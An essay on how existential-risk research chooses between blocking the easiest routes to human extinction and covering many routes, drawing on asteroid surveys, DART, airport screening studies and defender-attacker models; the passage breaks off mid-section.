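# Guarding the Easiest Routes to Human Extinction or Covering Many: How Existential Risk Research Sets Priorities

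## The question: guard the easiest routes or cover many

Existential risk research is the study of how humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, and what people can do to prevent it. Scholarship on the subject has grown over the last two decades, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes and the evidence on each. The candidates include asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered diseases, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and technologies not yet invented. No government or foundation can work on all of them at full strength, so each has to choose which to prioritize.

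Suppose a foundation can pay for ten research teams. One route to extinction looks easier than the rest, nine other known routes look harder, and there may be more that nobody has thought of. The foundation could put all ten teams on the easiest route. This is an example of *selective blocking*, which means working on one or a few named routes first. Or it could aim for *broad coverage*, which means spreading effort over many routes or using measures that work against many at once. In *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead asked an audience of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) the closely related question of whether to focus on specific pivotal challenges or on humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever comes.

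### What counts as a route, and where it ends

Extinction means the death of every human being. *Existential catastrophe* is a wider term, which Bostrom and Toby Ord both use to mean, roughly, extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counted as existential any risk of premature extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Ord's definition in *The Precipice* is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*).

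*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples of the second kind. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change might cut the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction.

The choice between the two endpoints changes what looks urgent. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, described how people who care about the very long run have shifted their attention from extinction towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She wrote that some actions help with both, such as a pause in AI development and good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Other work, such as closing off particular ways in which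 everyone could die, bears mainly on extinction. In a reply to her, the philosopher William MacAskill reported that respondents to a survey he ran at a summit that February ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among priorities and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned of selection bias, so the ranking shows little about the field at large, though it does show how much priorities can change when survival is not the only thing at stake.

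An *extinction pathway*, or route, is a chain of events that leads from a first cause to the death of every human. The chain has to be long because, as Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, people live scattered over the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have years of stored food. A disaster that kills most people therefore does not cause extinction unless it also reaches the survivors or prevents a long-term recovery.

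Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, lay out the stages for AI: a hazardous process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and finally preservation and recovery fail. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next. They conclude, in a point that applies well beyond AI, that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that nobody can say how overall risk has changed without looking at the alternative routes and the weaknesses that several routes share.

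### Ease, likelihood and tractability

People often speak of the "biggest" risk when they might mean any of three properties.

*Ease* is how little capability, effort and luck a route needs to end in extinction once it has begun or someone has attempted it. *Likelihood* is the overall probability that events take a route and reach extinction within a stated period. *Tractability* is how much a given amount of effort reduces a risk.

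Likelihood is the chance that a route begins, multiplied by the chance that it then runs all the way to the end. Ease bears mainly on the latter. Take a route that would succeed one time in ten, but that has only a one in 100,000 chance of beginning this century. It contributes one chance in a million. A much harder route, which would succeed one time in a thousand but has a one in ten chance of beginning, contributes one in 10,000, a hundred times as much. (The figures are invented.)

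Biotechnology gives a real example of ease without matching likelihood. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that progress in the field lowers the cost, expertise and equipment that a dangerous project needs, and could in future put globally catastrophic capabilities within reach of small groups. He also expects groups that want such an outcome to be rare. They are not imaginary: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the ambition of wiping out everyone except its own several thousand members. But a route that gets easier each year stays unlikely for as long as almost nobody tries it. (Ease does push likelihood up a little by itself, since it enlarges the pool of people who could try.)

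Technologies that do not exist yet may be a likely route to extinction but a hard one to reduce. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks they plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of extinction. If a foundation accepted his judgement and sent all ten teams to work on them, the teams could not design specific safeguards against devices that nobody has conceived. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the general point that the most concerning risk need not be the most valuable one to act on.

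Researchers who focus on the most likely disaster in an area may never study the most likely route to extinction, because the two are seldom the same. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticizes work on climate change and species loss for this, saying that it attends to serious but survivable harm and hardly at all to the small chance of something truly catastrophic.

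### The case for blocking and the case for breadth

The first argument for selective blocking is that resources are scarce. Ten teams spread over dozens of problems may solve none of them. If most of the risk lies on one or two routes, work on the others is largely wasted, so some researchers divide their attention according to estimated probabilities. Researchers can also measure progress on a specific route, for example by counting the asteroids astronomers have found, whereas no one can count the catastrophes that better education has averted.

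Another argument for targeted work is that it is neglected. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, cites Ord's point that broad efforts to improve the world already receive tens of thousands of times more funding than efforts aimed at particular existential risks. Even someone who believes broad efforts work somewhat better should then give the next pound to targeted work.

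Defenders of breadth respond with examples set in the past. Beckstead imagines a person in 1500 who reads a story about something like a telephone and resolves to help future people communicate over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would have been useless, but teaching, or defending science against its political and religious enemies, might have helped. The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a harsher example, an Englishman of 1500 who spends his life researching the Devil because he wants to save humanity from destruction.

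Ord replies that the comparison is misleading because most of today's risk comes from technologies people have developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Someone worried about nuclear weapons can know what to work on, which the Englishman in 1500 could not. This seems right, but it applies best to dangers that already exist. For future dangers, a researcher today is in roughly the same position as the Englishman, though without having to look as far ahead.

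Two further considerations favour covering many routes, and neither depends on history. One is the *unlisted route*, which no one has yet identified or studied. Selective blocking does nothing about it, almost by definition. The other is the *adaptive threat*, an actor who can switch to another route when someone blocks the first. A terrorist, unlike an asteroid, can adapt, so blocking the easiest route may only send him to the next easiest. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an actor bent on killing everyone could also anticipate the survivors' plans and respond to them.

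Selective blocking is also difficult because someone must first find out which routes are easiest. Publishing a detailed answer would create an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information, because an attacker could use the same ranking that defenders need.

### Two forms of breadth

"Broad coverage" can mean two different ways to spend money. One is to fund work on more routes, with a separate team for each. The other is to fund work on a *shared step*, a stage that many routes must pass through, so that blocking it weakens all of them.

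Simple arithmetic shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the easiest route carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century and each of the nine others carries 0.1 per cent, for a total of about 1.9 per cent across the known routes. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the easiest route is the most likely one. Suppose also that one team working on a route cuts its risk by a tenth, while ten teams cut it by only half because the later teams have less left to find.

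- All ten teams on the easiest route remove 0.5 percentage points.
- One team on each of the ten routes removes 0.19 points.
- Ten teams on a step that every route shares, if they can cut every risk by a fifth, remove 0.38 points plus a fifth of whatever the unlisted routes carry.

On these numbers, giving every route its own team is a poor plan. The better choice is either blocking the easiest route or weakening the shared step, and weakening the shared step reduces risk more once the unlisted routes carry more than 0.6 per cent. If the threat is adaptive and half of the risk removed from the easiest route reappears on the others, blocking reduces risk by only 0.25 points, and weakening the shared step is better even if there are no unlisted routes. In each case, the foundation should compare the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains after a measure has taken effect, because a figure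 for the blocked route alone would leave out most of it.

Real measures range from narrow to broad. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put research on deflecting asteroids at the narrow end, since it guards against a single risk. Measures against a whole class of risks fall in the middle. For example, restricting access to dangerous information may hinder many kinds of malicious group, whatever they plan to attack. Work on a *risk factor*, a condition that makes many risks worse without directly causing extinction, is at the broad end. Their example is regional war, which can damage the international cooperation that many defences depend on.

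A measure can cover many routes and still be specific. The EA Forum entry distinguishes the number of causal *paths* by which a measure works from the number of causal *steps* on each path. Promoting peace has many of both. A measure against a step that many extinction routes share can have many paths but few steps on each, which makes it easier to check. Ord's point about funding is also much weaker here, because the vast sums spent on schools and economic growth do not show that anyone is funding work on these shared steps.

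There may not be many such steps. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a study of which places could best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several other catastrophes, found no place on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Some features, including geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government, helped in several scenarios. But many protective features conflict, so a country has to trade protection in one scenario for protection in another. Australia did best across the scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation.

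### Nothing to count

The calculations above used numbers that nobody knows. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American research organisation RAND, says that *deep uncertainty* exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. Human extinction involves all three problems. Teams that model the climate after a nuclear war disagree about how much soot would rise and how far it would spread. The probabilities cannot be based on a historical record, because humans have never gone extinct. Philosophers also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Greaves observes that some theories of population ethics do not clearly imply that premature extinction would be enormously bad.

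Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past ones, but for human extinction the best available record is one of long survival. Bostrom explains why this record is only partly reassuring. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which is good evidence that they are unlikely to cause extinction in the next hundred, but it has no such record with new technologies.

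A very small calculated probability does not settle the matter either, because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. Suppose also that, if the analysis is mistaken, the probability of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

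The evidence in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review is uneven, and it is best for natural hazards. He cites one estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that puts the chance of extinction from such hazards below one in 870,000 per year, though a critic replies that modern civilisation is fragile in ways our ancestors were not. For climate change, there is plenty of data on warming but little on the most extreme outcomes, and two researchers he cites judge the direct risk of extinction very low. He knows of no credible work that shows a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause extinction. Expert judgements of the risk from engineered diseases range from "extremely low" to one in 30 this century. Nuclear war could kill billions according to some models, but seems unlikely to kill everyone directly. For AI, the evidence consists largely of argument and opinion. In a 2024 survey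 of 2,778 authors in the field, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad, while many leading researchers thought such outcomes highly unlikely. He adds that several disasters in combination may be more dangerous than any one alone.

So the evidence is strongest where the risk appears smallest. This is a problem for selective blocking, because a funder who insists on measurable progress will tend to end up working on natural hazards, while one who follows the largest estimates is relying mostly on judgement. Some analysts respond with decision rules that do not use probabilities.

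Much can be settled without agreed probabilities, however, by asking four questions of the particular danger.

If researchers can be confident that they know every route to extinction that matters, they can work through the list in order, and each route they block leaves one fewer to address. But if they keep finding new routes, they have to spend some of the budget on measures that don't depend on the list.

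A natural hazard does not change in response to defenses, but attackers can switch to another route when one is blocked. The benefit of blocking an attack route therefore depends on how much harder the next one is and how many attackers would give up instead of taking it.

**Can anyone measure progress?** A funder needs some sign that the work is reducing extinction risk, and the number of papers or patrols doesn't show that. Progress is usually easier to measure when the work guards named routes, although a count of blocked routes can mislead if attackers have switched to others.

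The choice depends partly on whether the routes share steps. If they do, one well-chosen measure may protect against several routes, even ones nobody has listed, so covering many routes need not mean running ten thinly staffed projects. If they don't, each route needs its own measures, and the case for starting with the worst ones is much stronger.

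## Asteroid surveys: closing one well-measured route

Near-Earth asteroids are rocky bodies whose orbits come close to Earth's. Astronomers have listed nearly all of the large ones over about three decades, which makes these surveys an example of people choosing one route to catastrophe and nearly finishing the work on it.

In 1994 pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left marks in its atmosphere larger than the Earth, which helped to prompt the search for dangerous asteroids. Four years later Congress ordered NASA to find, within ten years, 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact would do damage worldwide. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, or some 20 per cent, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed 90 per cent. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874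 found and an estimated 50 still to find, so the search is about 95 per cent complete.

In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder goal, to find 90 per cent of the asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region, though not the whole world. NASA missed the deadline by a long way. NASA OIG's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* reports that the agency had found 24 per cent by 2014. NASA's figures for August 2025 were 11,373 found and about 14,000 remaining, which is 45 per cent found. In February 2026 its planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40 per cent, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

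These percentages differ partly because astronomers have to estimate the total number of asteroids, including those nobody has seen. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, combined a model of the whole population with a model of what past and present telescopes could have detected, and arrived at 38 per cent. Size is also hard to judge, since most telescopes record an asteroid's brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one.

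NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find many of the rest. It will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it can find very dark ones, and it can search closer to the Sun than ground-based telescopes can. Engineers finished testing its sunshade in March 2026 and delivered it ahead of schedule in May, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026). Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives the planned launch date as September 2027, while NASA OIG gives 2028. Grav expects the list to be about 76 per cent complete after the telescope's five-year survey. NASA OIG expects the telescope to need 10 to 12 years to reach 90 per cent, which would be close to 2040.

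### How a list lowers the estimated risk

A survey doesn't move any asteroids, so it may seem odd that it lowers the risk at all. What it lowers is the estimate.

Astronomers start with how often an average near-Earth asteroid hits the Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports a simulation of five million such objects, in which three hit, and derives a chance of about 4 in a billion per object per year. For the 924 or so asteroids over 1 kilometre, that comes to one impact every 270,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 2,700 per century. (The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, had put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact at one in a few thousand per century.)

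Each time astronomers find an asteroid, they calculate its path for roughly the next hundred years. If it will miss Earth, they can remove its share from the risk estimate. None of the known objects has a meaningful chance of hitting, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 50 large asteroids still undiscovered. At 4 in a billion per asteroid per year, their combined risk is 1 in 5 million per year, or 1 in 50,000 per century. In 1998, with more than 700 undiscovered, the same calculation would have given about 1 in 3,500 per century.

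Surveys have made much less progress on asteroids of 140 metres or more. The chance that at least one of all 25,000 would hit Earth is about 1 in 100 per century, and for the 14,000 not yet found it is about 1 in 180.

Three simulated impacts are a small sample for estimating a rate. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* compares published estimates for objects above 140 metres, which range from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000 per year, a fiftyfold spread. But the proportion of the risk that a survey removes doesn't depend on the rate. If astronomers have found 95 per cent of the large asteroids and none of those is going to hit, about 95 per cent of the risk from large asteroids is gone.

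This assumes that the missing asteroids are like the ones on the list. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* supports the assumption, concluding that the missing asteroids are probably on similar orbits unless some bias has gone unnoticed throughout the history of asteroid discovery. Nobody can say that unlisted routes to extinction probably resemble the listed ones.

The estimated chance of an impact can also rise before it falls. Astronomers spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and its estimated chance of hitting the Earth grew for a while before better observations showed that it posed no threat. Apophis, a larger asteroid, stayed on the same path, but radar observations in March 2021 ruled out its last possible impacts, including one in 2068, according to the *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre.

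The search for large asteroids has not yet prevented a catastrophe. The estimated risk fell because astronomers found no large asteroid on its way to the Earth. Had they found one, the estimate would have jumped to nearly 100 per cent, and people would have had to act. The protection a search provides depends on the chance of finding such an asteroid multiplied by the chance that people can use the warning. If nobody could deflect the asteroid or prepare for its effects, even a complete list of asteroids would not make people safer.

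The list also has a gap for comets, some of which arrive from far beyond the outermost planet with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. If the share is a quarter, finding 95 per cent of the large asteroids has cut the total hazard by only about 70 per cent, and comets account for most of what is left.

These figures are not probabilities of extinction. Sagan and Ostro set the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across, which they thought would probably kill more than a billion people, mostly through starvation and disease. Most of humanity would survive, and measures to maintain the food supply could save many of those who would otherwise die. Impacts like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago are much rarer. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe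 from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million.

### Moving an asteroid

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across that circles a larger one. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the crash shortened it by 33 minutes, much more than scientists had predicted. The crash changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, according to *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026). A real defence would have to change an asteroid's path around the Sun, and in March 2026 NASA reported that the crash had also altered the pair's path, according to Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid*.

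ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026 to inspect the results. Its first images show a stadium-sized crater spanning the whole width of Dimorphos and hundreds of boulders orbiting the two asteroids (IT-Online, *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*, 2026). Dimorphos is also tumbling. Researchers need its mass to work out how much momentum the crash transferred and how other asteroids might respond, but the Hera team has not yet measured it.

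DART leaves the problem of deflecting large asteroids mostly unsolved. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so a 1-kilometre asteroid of the same density would be about 290 times as heavy as Dimorphos. The same crash would change its speed by about a hundredth of a millimetre per second, which would move it around 300 metres in a year, when it might have to move thousands of kilometres to miss the Earth. The drift builds up somewhat faster along a real orbit, but still far too slowly. A defence against large asteroids would need far more momentum than DART supplied, or some other method. The most discussed method in 1994 was nuclear explosives, which nobody has tested on an asteroid.

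### Why astronomers could nearly finish

Asteroids are not an adaptive threat, so once astronomers have ruled out an impact, it normally stays ruled out for decades.

The list is also finite, though astronomers were unsure at first how long it was. Sagan and Ostro put the number of asteroids over 1 kilometre at about 2,000, more than twice the present estimate, so part of the fall in estimated risk came from learning that there were fewer to find. The total now looks fairly secure. Astronomers found more than 3,000 new near-Earth objects in 2025, but according to the ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026), undiscovered large ones have become increasingly rare, as one would expect if almost all of them had been found.

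Astronomers could plan their search because progress was easy to count. Sagan and Ostro described the Spaceguard proposal, whose designers estimated that six telescopes could find more than 95 per cent of the large asteroids within 30 years for 300 million dollars. Astronomers did not follow that plan exactly, but 27 years after Congress set its goal, they had found about 95 per cent. Hardly anyone working on engineered pandemics or advanced AI could make and check such a forecast.

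### A measurable risk or a large one?

It is unclear whether governments chose asteroids because the danger was large or because they could measure it. Sagan and Ostro raised this question themselves when they calculated that an impact killing 1.5 billion people every 500,000 years averages 3,000 deaths a year. Smoking was then killing about 3 million people a year, so by that measure asteroids were a minor problem.

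One reply is that the end of civilisation, or of the species, is a different kind of disaster from the same number of deaths spread over many years. Sagan and Ostro took this reply seriously, but pointed out that anyone who makes it has to compare asteroids with other disasters of the same kind, such as new pandemics, biological weapons and unexpected feedbacks in global warming. They asked what systematic effort anyone was making to identify all such disasters and to show that asteroids were the most dangerous. Judging by the evidence ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed, asteroids probably were not.

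A better defence of the survey is that it was cheap. Sagan and Ostro called Spaceguard a reasonable and cost-effective precaution, and their figures support this. Spread over a century, 300 million dollars comes to about 1,000 dollars per expected death, assuming that people could deflect any asteroid the survey found. It makes sense to deal with a small risk before a larger one if the small one costs little to remove and nobody yet knows how to reduce the larger one. Measurable progress helps the funder, but it doesn't show how big the risk was to begin with.

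If the concern is extinction, this defence supports the 1998 goal much better than the 2005 one. *On the Need for a Near-Earth Object Characterization Constellation in Low-Earth Orbit* (2023) calls the 140-metre threshold "relatively arbitrary". It also reports that after an asteroid of about 20 metres exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, scientists revised their estimates and attributed much of the residual risk to bodies only 10 to 50 metres across. Governments have good reason to protect cities and regions, but most of what asteroid surveys could do against extinction was complete by about 2011. Further searches for smaller objects add little protection against extinction, though they are easy to continue because their progress is measurable.

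### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro had a more alarming objection to the next step, building the means to deflect asteroids. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push a harmless one towards it. People now call this the deflection dilemma. The chance of a natural impact large enough to disrupt civilisation was one in a few thousand per century. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher, because "madmen exist" and sometimes come to power in modern states. A fuller list of asteroids would make the problem worse by giving such a person more to choose from.

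They wanted astronomers to carry out the survey and governments to delay building deflection systems until someone found a threatening object. The survey would probably give decades of warning, so waiting would do almost no harm.

Others, including Founders Pledge in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, have good reason to think the danger of misuse is slight. An attacker would need an advanced space programme and might have to wait years for the result. A government with those means could probably obtain nuclear weapons, which are faster and easier to aim. Sagan and Ostro conceded that many countries would probably be watching any suitable asteroid, though they doubted that all of them would share their data. Ord calls a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but adds that it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

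The survey's success has strengthened the case for waiting. With only about 50 large asteroids still undiscovered, a standing defence would have little to do. Waiting works less well against comets, which may give only months of warning. It is also safe only if people know that deflection works, which is a reason to run tests like DART without building a fleet. Governments have ended up close to this position, perhaps more because of budgets than because of Sagan and Ostro's argument. They have run one successful test, and NASA OIG reports that the agency has no further deflection missions planned.

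A fleet of deflection spacecraft could also turn a natural hazard into an adaptive threat, because someone able to steer asteroids could choose which one to use as a weapon and when.

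## Airport metal detectors: attackers who change route

Airport screening is the best-studied case of a government closing an easy route to attackers who could take another. In 1972 American travellers could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and hijackers had seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States in five years, according to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*. Compulsory screening of every passenger began on 5 January 1973. Evans's *Aircraft Hijacking* counted 277 hijacked aircraft, American and foreign, from 1969 through 1972. Hijackers seized nine aircraft, none of them American, in the first eight months of 1973.

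Metal detectors deserve only part of the credit for the fall in hijackings. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, point out that two other measures followed the detectors within about a month. The United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, many of whom had wanted to get to Cuba, and the aviation regulator required police at every passenger checkpoint. Their analysis of 826 attempts worldwide up to 1985 cannot separate the effects of the three measures. Once all three were in force, the rate of new attempts on flights from US airports was about 80 per cent lower, and the chance of such an attempt succeeding fell from 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

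Hijackers also had more to fear after the attempt. Landes's *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* records that the police caught every offender from 1973 to 1976, and that the courts had begun to hand down sentences averaging almost 30 years. Dugan and colleagues report Landes's forecast that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings in those years, beyond the 11 that took place, if screening had not been compulsory and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level.

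Dugan and colleagues found that new hijacking attempts came faster after a run of successful hijackings, but not after a run of attempts in general. If success attracts imitators, stopping hijackers at the gate may also prevent some later attempts.

### Where the attacks went

Airport screening and related security measures very probably reduced hijackings. But someone who can no longer hijack an aircraft can still kidnap a diplomat, and a count of hijackings wouldn't include the kidnapping.

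Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for this effect in quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They combined vector autoregression with intervention analysis. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters, so it can detect when a fall in one kind tends to precede a rise in another. Intervention analysis adds a term for each policy, which switches on at the date the policy began. The size of that term estimates how much the policy changed the number of attacks of each kind, including kinds it never targeted.

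They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. Some kinds of attack were therefore substitutes, with one rising as another fell, while others were complements and fell together. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations, perhaps because fortifications give people less protection once they leave the building. In an account published by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when attackers targeted people instead of facilities, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people.

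*Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, an entry in the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database, describes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies and found the same pattern. On average, airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant.

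These figures are too weak to prove that every blocked hijacker switched to another kind of attack. The combined effect isn't statistically significant, so it may be zero, or it may be real but hidden by noise. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they overlap heavily and are not five independent tests. Counting attacks also gives a bomb that hurts nobody the same weight as one that kills dozens.

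Dugan and colleagues found a more serious reason for doubt when they split hijackings by motive. The 1973 measures significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists, such as extortionists and people who wanted a flight to Cuba, but not those by terrorists. If terrorists kept hijacking as before, something else must explain the extra kidnappings and assassinations. *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010), a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, suggests possible explanations, including competition between armed groups and their relationship to public opinion.

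But the finding of "no significant effect" is weak, because the sample included only 123 terrorist attempts. The best estimate is that their rate fell by nearly half, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of three-quarters to a small rise. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that they found only weak support for the difference between terrorists and others. So there is fairly good evidence that some terrorists switched, but poor evidence about what share did.

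### A defender who moves first

Economists had expected something like this. Enders argued in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups have limited money and people, so when one kind of attack takes more resources, they should move to similar kinds, much as a business would. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains that in the usual models, the government acts first, the terrorists respond, and a defence works by making an attack take more resources or less likely to succeed.

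Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, asked how a defender should divide a budget among several targets against an attacker of this kind. Spending on a target lowers the chance that an attack there would succeed, though never to zero, and each extra pound buys less protection than the one before. The attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget, then attacks the target with the largest *a* × *p*, where *a* is the target's value to the attacker and *p* is the probability that an attack on it would succeed.

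The attacker knows how much each target is worth to both sides, but the defender knows only her own losses and has to guess what the attacker values, which may be publicity as much as damage. In an earlier summary, also titled *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) notes that the "targets" can equally be different kinds of attack on one place, so the model can be used for routes to extinction.

When the budget is tight and targets differ widely in value, it is often best to leave the minor ones undefended, even if an attack on them would be certain to succeed. An attacker will probably ignore them anyway. Bier applies the point to a rule that guaranteed every US state at least 0.75 per cent of federal preparedness grants, which directed some money to Wyoming instead of New York.

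A target can even be too secure. Suppose a warehouse is worth 10 to the defender and a power station is worth 100, but the attacker values them equally. An attack would succeed 1 per cent of the time at the warehouse and 10 per cent at the power station, so the attacker chooses the power station, and the defender's expected loss is 10. If the defender relaxes security at the warehouse until an attack there would succeed 11 per cent of the time, the attacker switches to the warehouse and the expected loss falls to 1.1. The defender is better off even if relaxing security saves her no money.

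This trick depends on some losses being smaller than others, but every route to extinction ends in the same loss. If the attacker cares only about achieving extinction, every route is also worth the same to him. He then takes whichever route is most likely to succeed, and the defender gains nothing by making any route easier.

Bier also shows that when each target has its own defender, the defenders together spend too much, because each one benefits from pushing the attacker elsewhere. Part of that spending only moves the danger to other targets. She suggests that the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers when it made the mail safer. A government agency responsible for one route to extinction would have the same incentive to report the route as closed without asking where the attackers went.

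### The gap to the next route

Suppose that losses and values in the model are equal, and that an attacker gets one attempt and has three routes, with chances of success of 8, 2 and 1 per cent. Closing the 8 per cent route lowers the attacker's best chance to 2 per cent. If there are instead ten routes at 8 per cent each, closing nine of them leaves the best chance at 8 per cent.

| Routes closed, easiest first | Best remaining chance: routes at 8%, 2% and 1% | Best remaining chance: ten routes at 8% |
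|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% |
| 3 | 0% | 8% |
| 9 | – | 8% |
| 10 | – | 0% |

Closing the easiest route lowers an attacker's chance of success by the gap between that route and the next easiest. The gap is six percentage points in the three-route case and zero in the ten-route case. If the chance that someone makes an attempt this century is one in a thousand, closing the 8 per cent route lowers the risk from 80 in a million to 20 in a million.

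Making the 8 per cent route harder does no further good once its chance of success has fallen to 2 per cent, because the attacker would then do just as well on the 2 per cent route. The defender then has to work on both routes together, and the 1 per cent route needs no defence until both of the others have fallen to 1 per cent. So closing the easiest route usually means making it as hard as the next easiest, which may take much less effort than closing it completely.

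Bier gives an example in which the gap is tiny: a technology makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those with more than 100 storeys get it. If attackers turn to buildings with 99 storeys instead, the owners of the tallest buildings are safer, but society as a whole is hardly any safer.

People who argue that there are too many routes to extinction to block are in effect making the ten-route argument. If many routes are about equally easy, spending money to block them has no benefit until the last one is closed, and no benefit at all if there is an equally easy route that isn't on the list. Bier reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, and calls defending large numbers of individual targets "a hopeless task". If *N* targets look identical to the defender, each has a 1/*N* chance of being attacked, but defending each one costs about the same however large *N* is,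 so for large enough *N*, none is worth defending.

Her version applies poorly to extinction. It depends on comparing the cost of a defence with the expected loss it prevents, and when the loss is everyone's death, even a small chance of preventing it could justify a large cost. The ten-route argument does not depend on this comparison, because its claim is that closing nine routes does not lower the risk, however much one is willing to pay.

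Both arguments assume that the attacker gets only one attempt. Bier justifies this by supposing that an attack would use up the attacker's resources or lead to capture. The ten-route result is very different without this assumption. An attacker who could try all ten routes in turn, with an independent chance of success on each, would succeed about 57 per cent of the time, and closing nine routes would cut that to 8 per cent. Natural hazards resemble this case because asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions occur independently of each other, so closing a natural route removes its whole share of the risk.

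The defender has better options than the ten-route case suggests. One is to find out whether the routes really are equal. If intelligence shows that attackers strongly favour one route, the defender can treat it almost as if it were the only one, which Bier finds is the best policy when the other targets are numerous and alike. The defender can also make attacks by any route less worthwhile, for instance by improving the odds of catching plotters early. If such a measure cut all ten chances from 8 to 6 per cent, it would do more than closing nine routes.

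### What keeps attackers from switching

The gap rule is based on the assumption that switching to the next route takes an attacker no time or resources. Real attackers face obstacles when they switch, and most of these make blocking a route worth more than the gap.

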